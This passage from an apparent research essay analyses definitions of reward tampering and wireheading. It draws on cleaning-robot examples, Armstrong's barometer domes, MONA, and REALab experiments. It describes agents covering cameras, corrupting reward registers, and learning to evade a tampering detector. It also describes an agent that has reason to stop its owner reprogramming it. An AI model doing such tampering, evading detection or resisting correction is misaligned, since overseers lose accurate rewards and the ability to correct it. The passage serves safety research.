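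The test handles several cases that the earlier definitions could not. It detects a photograph over the lens even when the floor is clean and the observed reward is correct. It also separates wiping the lens, which doubles the response, from covering it, which removes the response. A blank view fails the test just as a false one does, which fits *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), where falsifying a report and hiding an observation both count as input tampering. A hypothetical self-driving car in the reward-tampering paper also fails the test. The car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. If somebody towed the car to another street, the reading would still show the destination.

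When a robot turns its camera away from the middle of the room, dirt there no longer affects the image, just as if the robot had put a photograph in front of the camera. If any loss of response counted as tampering, a robot could never move its camera without tampering.

In the last column, the turned camera has gained a response to the corner, while the photographs leave no response to anything. Counting only a total loss of response as tampering would separate these cases, but it would misclassify others. It would allow a photograph that covers three quarters of the lens, or three fake diamonds if the fourth tile stayed clear. It would also count a robot as tampering when it points its camera at the ceiling while it recharges. Simply preferring larger responses wouldn't work either, because the lamp makes dirt ten times as visible whether or not the camera is there to look for dirt.

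The intended range therefore has to distinguish the turned camera from the photographs, but the formalism takes this range as given, and Everitt and colleagues offer no procedure for finding it. Whoever draws the model has to stipulate such distinctions, a kind of stipulation that Stuart Armstrong has criticised in causal diagrams. A set of allowed settings may also be too simple to describe the range. An owner may be happy for the camera to point at the corner briefly but not all day. While the camera points at the corner, $\Theta^O_t$ is the same in both cases, so the owner would have to specify which sequences of settings are allowed.

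### Two cases near the edge

An earlier version of the reward-tampering paper included the grasping claw among its examples of input tampering. The task-relevant feature is whether the claw is holding the object. When the claw hovers between the camera and the object, the image looks much the same whether or not it has a grip, so the camera's response to that feature is close to zero. But the camera itself has not changed. It never measured depth, and the claw moved to a position where this weakness mattered. The claw left the intended range if that range includes only positions where the view is informative, but not if it includes every position the claw can reach.

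The same version also described a hypothetical factory robot that sticks coloured tape around the building. The tape causes the neural network that serves as the reward function to classify all the boxes as correctly placed. If somebody moves a box, the pixels in the image still change, so the input still responds to the boxes, but the network's classification no longer does. By the footnote's test, this looks more like exploiting a weak reward function than tampering with its input, although the robot has physically altered the scene to do it.

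### A block in front of the camera

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a grid world where blocking a sensor can increase reward. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It receives a reward of 1 for a box and loses 0.01 for every step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, the episode continues after the other box falls in, and the agent can then push in the blocking box too. Without discounting, this increases the total reward as long as the longer route takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

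Blocking the camera's view with a box is clearly tampering under the intervention test, because putting the other box in the hole no longer changes what the camera sees. Yet the case does not strictly fit the definition by Everitt and colleagues, which concerns the reward function's input. Both rewards in the grid are for boxes that really went into the hole, and the camera only controls when the episode ends. Farquhar and colleagues still class it as tampering with the reward mechanism, which seems right, since the camera limits the agent to one reward. The definition therefore needs to cover every input that the training set-up relies on.

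The remedy proposed by Farquhar and colleagues does not require anyone to recognise the tampering. An ordinary agent learns to value an action by all the rewards that follow it, whereas their agent learns only from the immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful the action seems for the future. The overseer must not base this rating on the action's actual later effects. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that such an agent has an instrumental control incentive over the present state and the present rewards, but not over later ones. In the grid, the one-step agent did not learn to block the camera, while agents that optimised over longer horizons did.

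The protection covers only tampering that takes several steps to increase the reward. A cleaning robot has to fetch a photograph and tape before it gets any reward from using them, so training of this kind would give it no reason to start unless the overseer approved. But if overwriting the image file raises the reward in the same step, the robot can still learn to do that.

### Intended conditions for the reward function

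Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering similarly. The user assumes, explicitly or not, that certain *intended conditions* will hold, and hopes that under these conditions the reward function in use will match the intended one, at least eventually. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by causing one of the conditions to fail. The word "eventually" allows for a reward function that is still being learned from human feedback and is wrong at first through no fault of the agent.

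Typical conditions are that the agent does not tamper with the source code of the reward function or with the feedback that trains it. Taken literally, these conditions make the definition of tampering circular. A user can avoid this by stating them more concretely, such as by requiring that only the user's account may edit the program. But what counts as tampering then depends on which conditions are listed, just as it depends on the intended range in the case of inputs.

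The two definitions can treat an improvement differently. If the robot wipes its lens, it gets a better view within the intended range, so it has not tampered. If the designers made a typing error in the reward program and the robot corrects it, the program now matches what they intended, but the robot has broken the condition by editing it without permission. This counts as tampering because the conditions cover how a change is made as well as its result.

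Everitt, Kumar and Hutter illustrate reward function tampering in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* with a grid based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the player can change the rules by pushing the words on the board that state them. In their version, the words initially make diamonds rewarding. The grid has more rocks than diamonds, so the agent can get more reward by pushing the reward word to make rocks rewarding instead. Pushing words is a normal part of the puzzle game, and it counts as tampering in the grid only because the agent's user wanted diamonds and assumed that the word would stay where it was.

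Everitt and colleagues state that it is impossible to determine in a standard Markov decision process whether the agent has tampered with its reward function. For example, we can write the original grid, which has one diamond and three rocks, as a standard Markov decision process whose states record the settings of the two reward tiles. Flipping the rock tile and delivering all four objects then leads to a reward of 4 per step, while delivering only the diamond leads to a reward of 1. An agent that flips the tile has solved this problem correctly, and nothing in the model distinguishes the flip from pushing a rock. Everitt and colleagues therefore represent the settings in use, $\Theta^R_t$, separately from the intended settings, $\Theta^R_*$.

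### Optimising the current reward function

An agent can lack a motive to change its reward function even if it is able to do so. An ordinary agent plans for the rewards that it will receive, which depend on whatever reward function is running at the time:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{m} R(S_k;\Theta^R_k).$$

In *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent simulates the same futures but scores them all with the reward function it has now:

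$$\sum_{k=t}^{m} R(S_k;\Theta^R_t).$$

In the grid, the plan to flip the rock tile and deliver everything is worth $1+3=4$ per step to the ordinary agent. The second agent judges the plan by its current reward function, which makes it worth $1-3=-2$, so it delivers only the diamond. It might do better with a different current function, but that function was already in place before it acted. In this agent's causal influence diagram, no path leads from its action through a future reward function to the rewards it is maximising, unless changing the reward function affects what the agent does later.

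Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for a design that could rewrite any part of its own code. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) allows scoring by either the current or the initial reward function. However, an agent that uses the initial one has to remember it, and that memory can also change.

To plan in this way, the agent needs *query access* to the reward function, so it can find out what reward a state would earn without going there. The reward function must also be able to take the agent's own description of a state as input. In the experiments on the *Baba Is You* grid, Everitt and colleagues used a version of this agent that learned separate values for rocks and diamonds and maximised whichever one the current reward word selected. An ordinary agent soon learned to move the word. It collected more reward than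 the new agent but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

The agent also has to assume something about what it will do later if its reward function changes. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner plans to reprogram it on Friday to polish furniture. A *time-inconsistency-considering* agent realises that it will stop cleaning after Friday, which is a loss by its current reward function. It therefore has a reason to stop the owner from making the change, and to protect its program from bugs and intruders. A *time-inconsistency-ignoring* agent plans as if it will go on cleaning whatever happens to its program. It has no motive to interfere with the owner, but also none to keep out an intruder. It may also waste effort. In the grid, it might deliver rocks and then, after an update, have to remove them to make room for diamonds.

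### The privacy assumption

The result depends on the reward function being *private* to the agent. This does not mean that the agent cannot reach it. It means that the reward function affects the rest of the world only through what the agent does:

$$T(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,\Theta^R_t,A_t)=T(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of the next state. If other people or machines can read the reward function and react to it, the equation fails. Imagine a charging station that inspects each robot's reward program and serves only those with a penalty for noise. The cleaning robot needs electricity to keep the floor clean, so even by its current function it gains by adding the penalty. An earlier version of the paper mentions a similar exception from game theory, where players can read each other's code and one of them may have to change its reward function to make a good contract.

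The analysis also assumes discrete time steps, a single fixed task, and an agent with well-defined action and observation channels. It covers agents that learn while acting in the real environment. Everitt and colleagues only expect many of the results to carry over to agents trained in advance on recorded data.

Even when all this holds, the agent may still tamper with its inputs. If the current reward function scores observations, it gives four fake diamonds in the goal area the same score as four real ones. The agent's action can still affect the reward through $\Theta^O$ and the observation. To address this, the paper proposes basing the reward on the agent's history or beliefs instead of its latest observation.

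### A practical version

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* describes a learning method based on the same principle, and its results show how much of the definition designers still have to supply. When the agent receives a reward that differs from what it predicted, it trains two copies of itself for a while, one with the new experience and one without. It then uses its current reward estimates to score how each copy would behave. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards that experience.

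Opryshko and colleagues tested this method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, where it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for each rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner used the switch. An agent using the new method rejected experiences of pushing rocks because learning from them led to behaviour that scored worse by its existing estimates.

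Another of the grid worlds involves input tampering. The agent should water tomatoes, which dry out at random, but stepping into a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The method worked only when the researchers gave the agent a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes. With a model that included the illusion, the agent would expect a garden full of watered tomatoes after stepping into the bucket, and would rate that outcome highly using its existing estimates. The method can therefore use the distinction between tomatoes and their appearance, but the researchers had to supply it.

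The method also needs some initial experience without hacking. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this in versions of each environment without the bucket or the switch, so they had already identified what should not be there. In one grid world, where the hack was a tile that gave a false bonus, 300 steps of this training were enough in every run, but without any, the agent hacked as much as an ordinary learner. For the simulated robots, random movement was enough because it rarely triggered the faults. The initial experience may account for much of the method's success. When the researchers dropped the comparison of copies and froze the reward estimates learned from that experience, the agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

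The full method guarantees that if the agent's estimate of each copy's true return is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the agent rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. But if the agent has already learned to value the wrong thing, the error in its estimate will not be small. For example, if the CoastRunners boat had learned to value the targets it knocks over, the method would let it keep circling.

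### Whether input tampering is gaming

The reward-tampering paper seems inconsistent about whether input tampering is gaming. Its introduction treats input tampering as a kind of reward tampering and excludes gaming from reward tampering, but its later section on inputs describes input tampering as a specific variety of gaming. These statements are consistent only if "gaming" has a different meaning in each section.

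In the introduction, the word seems to have a narrow sense that fits the CoastRunners boat, which did not interfere with the reward process. In the later section, it includes any case where an intact reward function rewards something its designers did not want, such as a photograph placed over the lens. Everitt and colleagues then separate the two kinds by whether the agent influenced the relationship between the task-relevant features and the input, so the distinction again depends on the intended range.

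Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" just as loosely in their post on the *Baba Is You* grid. They first describe it as actively changing the reward function, which would exclude the photograph, but later list observation tampering as one of the reward tampering problems.

The paper also describes a practical difference between the two kinds of tampering. The reward function is a program that takes a string of bits, so an engineer can run it on any input. But the function from the floor to the image takes a state of the world as its input, so to query it, someone has to put dirt on the floor.

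### Sharing the camera

In the model by Everitt and colleagues, the agent and the reward function receive the same observation. This weakens the motive to tamper, because an agent that covers the camera also blinds itself. In the diagram, a path runs from the observation through the agent's next action to a later reward, so the agent has a reason to keep the observation informative.

Suppose the cleaning robot's battery lasts 50 steps, and the robot needs its camera to find the charger. If it tapes a photograph over the lens, it earns 1 per step until the battery runs out, for a total of 50. If it leaves the lens uncovered and keeps the floor clean 90 percent of the time, it earns 90 over 100 steps and can continue. But if the reward function has a separate camera, the robot can cover that one, find the charger with its own, and earn 1 at every step for as long as it runs.

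A shared camera deters an agent from tampering only while the agent needs to see. An earlier version of the paper points out that the agent in the diamond grid would benefit from scouting and memorising the route to the goal area before covering its view with fakes. A cleaning robot that has learned the way to its charger could do the same. The agent in the grid with the two boxes does not depend on the camera at all, so the only drawback of blocking it is the extra steps.

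## Tampering judged by the purpose of the measurement

The natural way to decide a sensor's intended range is to consider what its designers wanted to measure. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, argues that any definition needs this information. He holds that wireheading is not a natural category and exists only relative to some goal.

### The button and the inspector

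Armstrong imagines a person helping to test an AI, who is supposed to press a button if the AI seems to be behaving well. The AI's reward depends only on whether the person presses it. The AI tricks them into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading. But suppose the person is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away. The same software playing the same trick is now doing what its designers want. Armstrong calls this efficiency, because pressing the button is the goal itself in the inspector's case but was only a proxy for the goal in the original case.

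Any test that considers only the program, its behaviour and the equipment around it must give the same answer in both cases, because those facts are the same. Measuring how the sensor responds does not help, since in both cases the person would press the button whether or not the AI behaved well. Anyone who thinks that only one of the cases is wireheading must also be considering what the button was for.

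The AI can't learn from its rewards what they are meant to measure. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

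A definition that depends on a goal can still give objective answers. Once the designers have said what the button is for, whether the AI has defeated that purpose is a question of fact. But the goal must belong to somebody, and the inspector's case involves both the designers and the inspector. If the inspector uses the button to record an honest judgement of the AI, the trick ruins the inspector's measurement even though it pleases the designers. Similarly, people say that jamming an enemy's radar interferes with it, however much the jammers' own side approves. On this view, the purpose that matters is that of whoever relies on the measurement, so Armstrong's two cases are both tampering and differ only in whether the designers welcome it.

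One reader, Gordon Seidoh Worley, extended this relativity by pointing out that heroin use looks like wireheading from an evolutionary perspective, but may feel to the user like getting what they want. Armstrong mostly agreed, but replied that addicts can also want not to take the drug, and that he had himself done things he did not want to do before, during or afterwards. So an agent may still be wireheading even when judged only by its own goals.

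### A narrow channel that stops measuring

If wireheading is relative to a goal, a definition should mention the goal. Armstrong proposed one that does in a later post, *Defining AI wireheading*. It begins with an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. He goes through six things it might do:

| What the AI does | Does the pressure of the atmosphere rise? | Armstrong's verdict |
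|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its internal reward counter | No | Wireheading |
| Alters the wire that feeds the counter | No | Wireheading |
| Threatens the people who decide what to send down the wire | No | Wireheading |
| Seizes the world's barometers and sets them high | No | Wireheading |
| Builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air | Only inside the domes | Wireheading |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Yes | A failure of alignment, but not wireheading |

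His definition assumes a goal $G$, which may be implicit, and a *measurement channel*, a part of the world whose state people read as evidence about $G$. The agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards $G$, it manipulates a narrow channel that was meant to measure $G$, and the channel no longer measures $G$ afterwards.

Definitions based on causal diagrams usually fix the channel in advance. They might count as tampering any change in the measured value without a change in the quantity itself. Armstrong accepts that such definitions are correct for the situations they describe, but says they leave out other examples. Under his definition, an observer looks at what the agent did and asks whether some feature of the set-up can usefully be described as a narrow channel. The counter, the wire, the people's statements, the barometers and the air around the barometers all qualify.

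This flexibility helps with the photograph hung in front of the cleaning robot's camera. The channel can include the air between the camera and the floor, so we don't need to decide in advance where the equipment ends. Hanging the photograph counts as tampering even if the floor is clean, but wiping the lens does not. Turning the camera to a clean corner counts only if the owner wanted it to watch the rest of the room.

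The phrase "instead of moving towards $G$" misses some tampering if we apply it to the robot's behaviour as a whole. The robot might scrub the floor every morning and also keep a photograph over its lens as insurance. Its behaviour as a whole moves it towards the goal, so it would not count as tampering, even though it has disabled the measurement. Applying the phrase to each act separately solves this, because putting up the photograph does nothing to clean the floor.

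The word "narrow" excludes cases like the carbon dioxide one. If the owners wanted high pressure for its own sake, the AI has given them what they wanted and the barometers are right. But if they wanted high pressure because it brings pleasant weather, the barometers have stopped measuring the goal, since high readings no longer indicate pleasant weather. Armstrong still does not call this wireheading, because the AI has changed the world on the same scale as the goal it was given.

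### Domes of every size

The dome example shows that wireheading has no sharp boundary. A dome around each barometer is wireheading, but Armstrong says that one dome around the planet, with extra air pumped in, would not be. Small domes could grow and merge until they covered the Earth, so some cases in between must be ambiguous.

A simple calculation shows what changes as they grow. Suppose the domes cover a fraction $f$ of the Earth's surface, every barometer is under one, and the AI raises the pressure inside by $\Delta$. Then

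$$\text{rise in the readings}=\Delta,\qquad \text{rise in the world average}=f\Delta.$$

With 10,000 barometers and domes of one square metre each, $f$ is about $2\times10^{-11}$ and practically none of the reported rise is real, whereas all of it is real at $f=1$. The gap between the reported and real rise, $(1-f)\Delta$, shrinks steadily as $f$ grows, with no jump to mark where a definition should draw a line. The calculation also depends on the goal. If the owners care only about the pressure in towns, domes over every town achieve everything they wanted while covering a small part of the planet.

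One reader objected that the growing domes are not a real problem, because a gradual change in the goal does not produce a gradual change in the best plan. An AI whose goal is high readings builds small domes, and an AI whose goal is high pressure everywhere builds one large dome, but no reasonably simple goal between these two leads to medium-sized domes.

This is right in some cases. Set $\Delta=1$ and give the AI a mixed goal, with weight $w$ on the world average and $1-w$ on the readings, and let covering the planet cost $c$ in total:

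$$U(f)=wf+(1-w)-cf.$$

The graph of $U$ is a straight line, so the best choice is always at one end. With $c=0.3$, an AI with $w=0.2$ builds the smallest domes it can, and one with $w=0.4$ covers the planet. But if each extra square kilometre costs more than the last, so that the total cost is $f^2/2$, an AI with $w=0.5$ does best by covering half the Earth ($f=0.5$). An AI that runs out of materials could also stop halfway. The objection therefore gives reason to expect fewer ambiguous cases in practice, but it does not rule them out or provide a way to classify a half-covered planet.

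### Goals as small as their sensors

Almost any instrument looks narrow compared with the whole atmosphere. To see what the word "narrow" contributes, suppose that an AI must keep a single thermometer at 20 degrees. If the owner wants the thermometer itself at that temperature, perhaps to calibrate it, then warming its bulb with a small heater does what the owner wants. The AI has complete control of the instrument, but this is not wireheading because it is neglecting no larger goal. Armstrong makes the same point about an AI competing with another for the highest score in a game. If its owners care only about the score, the AI is pursuing the correct objective however it gets the points.

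Suppose the thermometer sits beside a vial of about the same size, which the owner wants kept at 20 degrees. The AI warms the thermometer and lets the vial freeze. This is like pumping air into a dome around a barometer, except that the instrument is no smaller than the thing it measures. A particle detector can weigh thousands of tonnes and measure something smaller than an atom, and an AI that rigged it to report a discovery would plainly be tampering. Armstrong describes the measuring system as "much smaller" than what it measures "in some sense". If he means physical size, his definition misses both cases.

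A narrow manipulation would be better defined as one that changes the reading but leaves nearly everything the goal concerns unchanged. Warming the thermometer doesn't affect the vial, and rigging the detector doesn't create a particle. The carbon dioxide still falls outside the definition because it alters the atmosphere itself. Applying this definition requires knowing the goal, so "narrow" can't serve as an independent test of scale.

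Armstrong tests his definition on two cases. The first is a school that teaches to the test, training pupils in specific skills and having them memorise facts to raise their results. This may narrow their education, but teachers would do much the same anyway, and except in extreme cases the school has not taken control of a measurement channel. He is less sure about the second case, the CoastRunners boat, used earlier as an example of a corrupt reward. He thinks it is probably not wireheading, because the game is a small world in which the boat is supposed to go round and hit targets, and it has only found an unusual way to do so. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if an agent did something similar in a corner of a much richer game such as SimCity, where the score reflects taxes, population and many other things.

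Dharna and colleagues describe a real competition that comes close to the SimCity case, the 2021 NetHack Challenge. Programs played a dungeon game whose ultimate goal is to bring an amulet back to the surface. Success is so rare that developers commonly train agents on the game's score instead, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the dungeon. Many of the highest-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. NetHack is at least as rich as SimCity, so by Armstrong's reasoning these agents should be closer to wireheading than the boat was.

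That seems wrong. The agents did not interfere with the score, which counted each monster correctly and measured progress towards the amulet no worse than before they arrived. They exploited a weakness it already had. Armstrong's definition, read strictly, would exclude them, because it requires the channel to fail *after the agent's manipulation*. His intuition about rich games seems to depend on how badly the score represents the goal, which is a matter of gaming rather than tampering.

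### Counterfeit utility

Armstrong also wanted to improve on a broader definition. That definition compares an agent's true utility, which depends on the real world, with a substitute that the agent calculates from its own model of the world. The agent is wireheading if it systematically exploits differences between the two. The extra utility is counterfeit because it exists only in the agent's calculation.

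In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong objects that this definition is too general because it includes nearly every example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. He thinks all wireheading is an example of Goodhart's law, but many examples of the law are not wireheading. The two definitions classify the carbon dioxide case differently. If the AI's model records the pressure of the atmosphere but not which gases are in it, a planet covered in carbon dioxide scores as well as one with extra air. The AI is then exploiting a gap between its model and reality, which counts as wireheading under the broader definition even though nobody has touched a barometer.

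Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, gives human examples of counterfeit utility that include forging money, paying for favourable product reviews, selling imitations of famous brands and using contraception. In each case, he writes, people go directly for the reward without the productive behaviour it was meant to encourage. Contraception fits this description only if sex is judged by its evolutionary role in reproduction. A couple who do not want children defeat no purpose of their own by using it, so whether it counts as counterfeit utility depends on the choice of goal, as in the example of the inspector's button.

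Yampolskiy also lists several kinds of academic cheating together, but the narrower definition would separate some of them. A student who breaks into the school's computer to change a grade has taken control of a measurement channel. A student who copies an assignment has given the teacher false evidence without interfering with the marking, much like the robot with its photograph. Both count as tampering under Armstrong's definition, but cramming for the exam does not.

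Two episodes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, are useful tests because nobody staged them. Eurisko could change its own rules to make discoveries, and it rated each rule by how often it had contributed to a good result. In the first episode, a rule appeared whose only action was to find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, and it soon had a very high rating. This fits Armstrong's definition well, since the list was a small record meant to show which rules were useful, and the false entries stopped it from doing so.

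On other nights, Eurisko changed its standards so that making no errors was worth as much as making productive discoveries. It then met the new standard by doing nothing until morning. Yampolskiy calls this wireheading too, although every input remained accurate and the program really had made no errors. Armstrong's definition covers this only if the program's standards count as a measurement channel. In the terms used for the rock and diamond tiles, this is reward function tampering, because Eurisko changed how it valued its results.

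The broader definition can be applied without identifying a channel, but it requires more knowledge of the goal, because measuring the gap between true and substitute utility requires knowing the true utility of whatever the agent brings about. By contrast, someone can recognise that the domes have disabled the barometers by knowing only that the barometers were meant to measure the pressure of the open air.

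### Whether the distinction is worth drawing

Tom Everitt, lead author on the reward-tampering paper, replied to Armstrong that he had moved away from the word "wireheading". He preferred to separate gaming from tampering, and to divide tampering by what the agent alters: the reward function, the observations or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. He suggested that Armstrong's "wireheading" means "tampering with goal measurement" in these terms. Armstrong's category therefore includes reward function tampering as well as input tampering. It still depends on purpose, because the goal being measured is always somebody's goal.

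Another reader asked why anyone should distinguish wireheading from other reward hacking, when the remedy for both is a reward function that matches the real goals, or several with diminishing returns, so that exploiting any one of them gains little. Armstrong answered that different failures may need different remedies. A newsletter writer who summarised his post doubted that anyone would solve all wireheading without also solving specification gaming, because wireheading has no distinguishing features that a separate solution could use. But the writer accepted that narrower kinds of wireheading, such as reward tampering, do have such features and could have their own solutions.

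The cleaning robot example supports Armstrong's answer. If the robot's reward program ignores stains under the table, a better program can fix the fault. If a photograph covers the lens, even a program that judges every image perfectly will give the wrong reward, because the image shows another floor. The engineer has to protect the camera or use another source of information. Dharna and colleagues similarly distinguish flawed rewards, which usually require changing what the agent is rewarded for, from loopholes in the environment, which usually require fixing bugs or enforcing rules that nobody had written down. The newsletter's doubt is still reasonable for wireheading in Armstrong's wide sense, but it is much weaker for input tampering, where an engineer can look for a particular fault in the path from the world to the reward program.

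### How much of the goal a definition needs

One of Armstrong's readers proposed a definition of wireheading that leaves out purposes. Under this definition, an agent wireheads when it gains direct access to its reward function and sets it to the maximum, so that nothing in the outside world affects the reward function any more. The definition relies only on access and sensitivity, both of which an engineer could test. Armstrong replied that it needs the extra assumption that people do not want the reward at its maximum. The reward function is part of the world, like the AI, and someone might want it in that state.

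Anyone can check whether an agent changed a sensor, a program or a register, but classifying acts by where they occur does not always avoid judgments about what people want. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, for example, refers to a *desirable* state of the world in its definition of input tampering. The definition by Majha and colleagues avoids such words but can count a useful repair as wireheading.

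A value-neutral account can describe the interference, in which the robot put a photograph in front of the camera lens and the image stopped responding to the floor, but it does not settle whether the interference was improper. If "tampering" meant any interference, it would include every turn of the camera.

Judging tampering by a measurement's purpose may require much less than a full account of what people value. Armstrong came to believe that work on wireheading and related problems, such as designing AIs that have little impact or accept correction, needs at least a partial specification of human preferences. For the cleaning robot, this could be quite short. It would specify that the camera is there to report dirt, which parts of the floor it should cover and how often, and that the owner wants the image only as evidence about the floor. It could leave out how much the owner values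 a clean floor compared with quiet or electricity. Owners who disagree about those values can still agree that the photograph defeats the camera's purpose.

The weather-controlling AI needs a similar statement, that the barometers are there to measure the pressure of the open air. Under that statement, the small domes count as tampering. It doesn't settle how much of the Earth a dome must cover before the air inside counts as the open air. It also permits the carbon dioxide, because the barometers would measure that rise in pressure correctly. To object to the carbon dioxide, the AI's owners would have to explain why they wanted high pressure, and that people need to breathe.

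## Accident, intent and influence on people

A photograph blocking a camera's lens defeats the camera's purpose whether a draught blew it there or the robot taped it there. We can use the camera's purpose to tell that the signal has failed, but not whether the agent tampered with it. Anyone who wants to count cases of tampering in an experiment has to distinguish them from accidents or find a method that doesn't require the distinction.

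### Rewards stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world with no protected channel for rewards. The agent steers an avatar around a room and picks up apples. It receives its reward through a *register*, a physical object whose position represents a number. The main kind has two parts, a base block and an offset block. To send a reward of 1, the feedback program puts the offset block one unit from where the base block originally stood. The agent then reads the actual distance between the blocks.

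If the agent pushes the base block back by five units, the reading is 6 instead of 1, and every later reading is also too high by 5. If it pushes the offset block instead, only one reading is wrong, because the program puts that block back the next time it writes.

A register's corruption is the difference between the value written to it and the value read from it. Both values are available in the simulator, so nobody has to decide what the register is for or how it ought to respond. Kumar and colleagues also assume that the written value is always right, which excludes reward gaming and leaves only faults in delivery.

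An agent may bump a block while trying out random actions, or the simulated physics may shift it. The gap is the same whether the avatar threw the block or backed into it. The researchers admit they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that "actively" tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions the register needs, so they recommend measuring both the corruption and the performance on the true task, and comparing them with a baseline agent's.

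### The 2020 experiments

Uesato and colleagues trained agents in this world on a task called Unlock Door. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the avatar stands on a sensor, and taking it ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. They classed an episode as tampering if the written and read values differed by more than 10 at any point. These were the main results:

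| Agent | What it learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | True rewards, sent without registers | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | Rewards read from registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with detector | The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Imitation | A demonstrator's actions, sent without registers | 8% | 14.0 |
| Approval | Ratings of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
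| Decoupled approval | Ratings of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent pursued the blocks and ignored the apples. The approval agent receives a rating of each action's long-term value and maximises each rating separately. It gathered apples until its path took it near a register, then picked up the register and carried it around. It had no reason to go looking for a register, because it gained nothing from setting up a later chance to tamper. The decoupled agent uses the method described earlier, in which a false rating does not favour the action that caused it.

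Those approval figures are for agents that adjust their policy directly. In versions that estimate the value of each action, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent, still twice the baseline. The imitation figures are weak evidence about tampering, because those agents never learned through registers. Kumar and colleagues observed no tampering by an imitation agent that did learn through them. However, Uesato and colleagues found that imitators performed much worse with registers, and attributed this mostly to how the registers worked.

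The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. It caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that was not in its training data. But when Uesato and colleagues trained a new agent against it, the agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. This agent tampered without triggering the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

The baseline agent learned from true rewards that no block could change, so it had no motive to move the registers, but it still disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes. If the standard agent had the same accident rate, the motive would account for about 72 of the 78 percentage points in its disturbance rate. This comparison is strong evidence about the training method, but it doesn't identify which episodes were accidents. The accident rate may also differ between agents, since an agent that walks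 straight to the blocks has more chances to bump them.

Most of the disturbances in the baseline agent's 6 percent rate were avoidable. When Uesato and colleagues gave that agent the detector's penalty, its rate fell to 2 percent, while its true reward fell only from 14.8 to 14.4. Without the penalty, the agent had no reason to tamper but also no reason to be careful, so using it as the baseline treats carelessness as normal.

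These experiments are six years old and used small neural networks, simulated ratings and two training runs for most agents. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples, because agents that never came near a register did not discover tampering. Farquhar and colleagues later developed the short-sighted training described earlier and extended it to language models. Most of the recent experiments also use language models, and *Alignment Tampering* (2026) uses "tampering" for the way reinforcement learning from human feedback can end up optimising misaligned biases.

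### Three ways to knock over a camera

To call an episode deliberate, we need a definition of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proposes one based on an agent's reasons, which makes no claim about its inner experience. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

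In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would not want to light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He knew the fire would destroy the car but did not intend that, because he would still want to light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

The same test applies to the cleaning robot. Suppose its camera stands on a tripod, and the robot runs for ten steps, earning a reward of 1 for each step at which the image shows a clean floor. At the second step, although it could have gone round the tripod, the robot drives into it and knocks the camera over.

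- By accident: the robot doesn't know the tripod is there. It takes the direct route to a dirty patch, expecting to clean it by the second step and earn 8. The route round would take four steps and earn 6.
- As a foreseen side effect: the routes are the same, but the robot knows it will knock the camera over. The fallen camera will still show the patch, though not the rest of the room, which is already clean, so the fall does not affect the reward.
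- On purpose: there is nothing to clean on the direct route. The robot knows that the fallen camera will face a white wall, which the reward program takes for a clean floor.

Now suppose the camera were certain to fall at the second step whatever the robot did.

| Case | Through the tripod | Round the tripod | Round the tripod, if the camera falls anyway | Did the robot intend the fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
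| Accident | 8 | 6 | Not part of the robot's model | No |
| Side effect | 8 | 6 | 6 | No |
| On purpose | 8 | 6 | 8 | Yes |

The guarantee removes the robot's reason for hitting the tripod only in the last case. The accident fails the definition for a different reason. The definition uses the agent's own model of the world, and the paper proves that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its model.

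An agent may also have several reasons. Suppose a photograph taped to the lens gives the robot a false reward of 3 and also keeps the lens dry, which is worth another 3, while the taping costs 1. Taping is then worth 5. If the robot could have the false reward without taping, not taping would be worth only 3, so by the simple test it did not intend the false reward. A second motive would excuse it. The full definition avoids this by looking for the smallest *set* of outcomes $Y$ that accounts for the choice. Leaving aside a refinement for chance events, the condition is

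$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}],$$

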